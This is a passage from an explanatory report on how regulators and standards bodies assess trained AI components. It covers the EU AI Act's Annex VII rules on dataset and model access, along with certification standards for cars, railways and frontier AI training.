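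Article 15 concerns the result, requiring a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout its life. The developer must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Backups and other redundancy can contribute to robustness, so the article also covers part of what aviation engineers call resilience. Where appropriate, developers must protect the system against attackers who plant misleading training data or design inputs to cause mistakes.

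Neither article sets a numerical limit. Nessler and colleagues objected to the draft Act because it set no testable level of quality, and their objection still applies to the final text. Technical standards could provide test methods and perhaps limits, and the amended Act requires the European Commission to request such standards without undue delay.

### Datasets first, the model's internals last

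The European Commission's *Annex VII* reproduces the Act's rules for assessment by a notified body. The body first examines the developer's quality management system, which covers design, development and testing. It may visit the premises where this work happens, and it carries out periodic audits after approval.

Next, she examines the technical documentation of the individual system. Where relevant, and as far as her task requires, she must be given "full access to the training, validation, and testing data sets used", if appropriate through a remote connection. She can also demand more evidence or further tests. If she isn't satisfied with the developer's tests, she must carry out her own.

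The rules are much stricter about access to the model itself. The assessor gets access to "the training and trained models", including the relevant parameters, only if she needs it to judge whether the system complies. She must first exhaust all other reasonable means and find them insufficient, then make a reasoned request. The law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies to this access.

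This is nearly the reverse of certifying only the finished model, but the assessor can still test that model. She can submit images to the system and compare its answers with the correct ones without access to the weights. The restriction matters for methods that need the weights, such as formal verification or computing a Lipschitz bound. To use those, she would have to either ask the developer to run them or explain why nothing else is enough.

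The order works well for finding faults such as wrong labels and test data that overlaps with the training data, which an assessor can find in the datasets but not in the weights. The assessor would need the documentation to learn how many variants the developers tried on the test set.

Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, says these bodies should have access to manufacturers' datasets in a way that complies with data protection law. If necessary, they should also have access to independent, well-documented datasets for additional tests. These would serve much the same purpose as the fresh samples that Nessler and colleagues propose.

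Annex VII departs furthest from the finished-model view in its rule on unsuitable training data. If the data don't meet the Act's requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and explain what is wrong with the data, and the developer must retrain the system before applying again. Read strictly, this applies even if the system passed every test, so a developer might have to replace a good model with a worse one.

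Article 10 leaves room for judgement. It requires the data to be error-free and complete only "to the best extent possible", and only for the intended purpose. An assessor could accept a training set with extra images of rare conditions, or with a few wrong labels shown to have done no harm. It is not yet clear how strict notified bodies will be.

Under the full Annex VII procedure, the developer must inform the notified body of any later change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The Act also lets developers plan changes in advance, much as the FDA does. A planned change described in the original assessment is not a "substantial modification" and so needs no new assessment.

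### Which products the Act covers, and from when

The full Annex VII procedure applies mainly to biometric systems, such as face recognition, whose developers haven't fully applied the relevant standards. For most other high-risk systems that aren't part of a regulated product, such as programs that sort job applications, developers do the assessment themselves.

A separate test applies to products that already have their own safety rules. Under Article 6(1), as Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III* explains, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside assessment of the product. The 2026 amendments exclude systems that only improve convenience or performance, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. The heart software would probably be high-risk if sold in Europe, because European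 law requires outside assessment of most diagnostic software.

The AI Act treats products very differently depending on which of Annex I's two sections lists them. The 2024 Act put medical devices in Section A. The notified body checks products in this section against the AI Act's requirements during their usual assessment. The amended Article 43 applies parts of Annex VII to them, including the rules on quality management, datasets, additional tests, access to the model and retraining after a refusal. It doesn't apply the rule on later changes, so the law on medical devices determines what happens when a manufacturer retrains an approved model.

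The requirements for Section A products may still become lighter. The amendments allow the European Commission to limit certain requirements, including those in Articles 10 and 15, where a product's own law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies.

Civil aviation, cars and trains are in Section B, where almost none of the Act applies directly. Articles 10 and 15 and Annex VII do not. The Commission must, however, take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under the laws for those industries. In aviation, EASA's proposals on learning assurance are partly a response to the Act. A runway detector will therefore not go through an Annex VII assessment, but aviation rules may include similar ideas about data.

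The amendments also postponed the high-risk requirements. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act itself classifies as high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring. For AI in regulated products, it gives 2 August 2028 instead of the original 2 August 2027. So there is no experience yet of how often assessors will ask for datasets, or whether any will get to see a model's parameters.

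### Cars

The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A learned component can also cause an accident when everything works as designed, for example if a camera system doesn't recognise a pedestrian behind an open umbrella. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases. Under this standard, engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They improve the system or restrict its use until the risk from known hazards is acceptable, then look for unknown hazards through simulation and driving on public roads.

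ISO 21448 concentrates on how the vehicle behaves and discusses machine learning only in a non-binding annex. ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, gives the learning phase much more attention. Developers set safety requirements for the learned component and use them to derive requirements for its datasets. They then design, collect and check the datasets, and maintain them after the car goes on sale. They also have to justify their confidence in the training software. The specification is the car industry's closest equivalent to EASA's learning assurance.

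UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole product instead of a fixed series of steps. The safety case must address long lists of subjects, including machine learning and its data, and an independent assessor checks whether it is complete and sound. After retraining a network, the developer must work out which parts of the safety case the change affects and renew the evidence for them.

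Manufacturers follow these documents largely by choice, so the authorities' power over retraining comes from other sources, including, in Europe, United Nations Regulation No. 156 on software updates. An authority audits the manufacturer's procedure for managing updates and certifies it for up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer determines whether the update affects anything the vehicle's approval covers. If so, the manufacturer must get the approval extended before sending the update to customers' cars.

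The authority thus vouches for part of the organisation, as the FDA tried to do in its pilot, but the vehicle still needs approval. The difficult decision falls to the manufacturer, because every retraining changes the network's behaviour at least slightly. In the United States, no authority approves a car before sale. Manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet the federal standards, and the road safety agency can require a recall if it finds a defect.

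### Railways

The current European standard for railway software is EN 50716, which in 2023 replaced EN 50128 and a separate standard for software on trains. Like DO-178C, it prescribes a development process based on traceable requirements. It also specifies which roles must be held by different people, and an independent assessor judges whether the software is fit for purpose.

The binding part of EN 50716 has no steps for collecting data or training a model. Developers of a network that detects obstacles on the track must therefore, like those of the runway detector, propose their own evidence and convince the assessor that it is sufficient, so the outcome depends heavily on the assessor's knowledge of machine learning. A retrained network counts as changed software, so engineers must analyse the effects of the change and repeat the affected tests.

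A more general document, the 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI in safety functions, could help to fill the gap. It divides AI technology into three classes. In Class I, engineers can apply existing safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify properties the component should have and methods for achieving them. In Class III, they can't find suitable methods. A small network that imitates a known calculation might belong in Class I or II, while an obstacle detector will be in Class II at best. The report gives no binding requirements, but a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them.

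### A certificate for the process alone

In France, companies can get a certificate for the way they develop AI. LNE, which also took part in the MLEAP project for EASA, introduced this voluntary scheme in 2021. Its auditors check that a company has suitable procedures for designing, developing and evaluating its AI systems and maintaining them in use, and that its staff follow them. These include procedures for selecting data and for testing a model before delivery.

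The company must evaluate its models, but a buyer can't learn from the certificate what any model's error rate is, how robust it is or whether it is safe for a particular use. Because the certificate isn't tied to a model, retraining doesn't invalidate it.

Such a certificate can still help a buyer choose between suppliers, or give an assessor some reason to trust a company's records. It can't replace an examination of the product, and the FDA reached the same conclusion about its own appraisals of developers.

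### Large general-purpose models

Developers of the largest general-purpose models have a different reason to examine training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for safety cases before training runs continue. Such a model may write and run programs or use other software tools during training, so it could do harm before anyone has decided to release it, and testing the finished model would come too late to prevent that. A runway detector in training only produces positions that a program compares with labels, and a bad version does no damage until someone installs it in an aircraft. That reason for supervising training therefore doesn't apply to the detector, whose training matters to an assessor only as evidence about the finished component.
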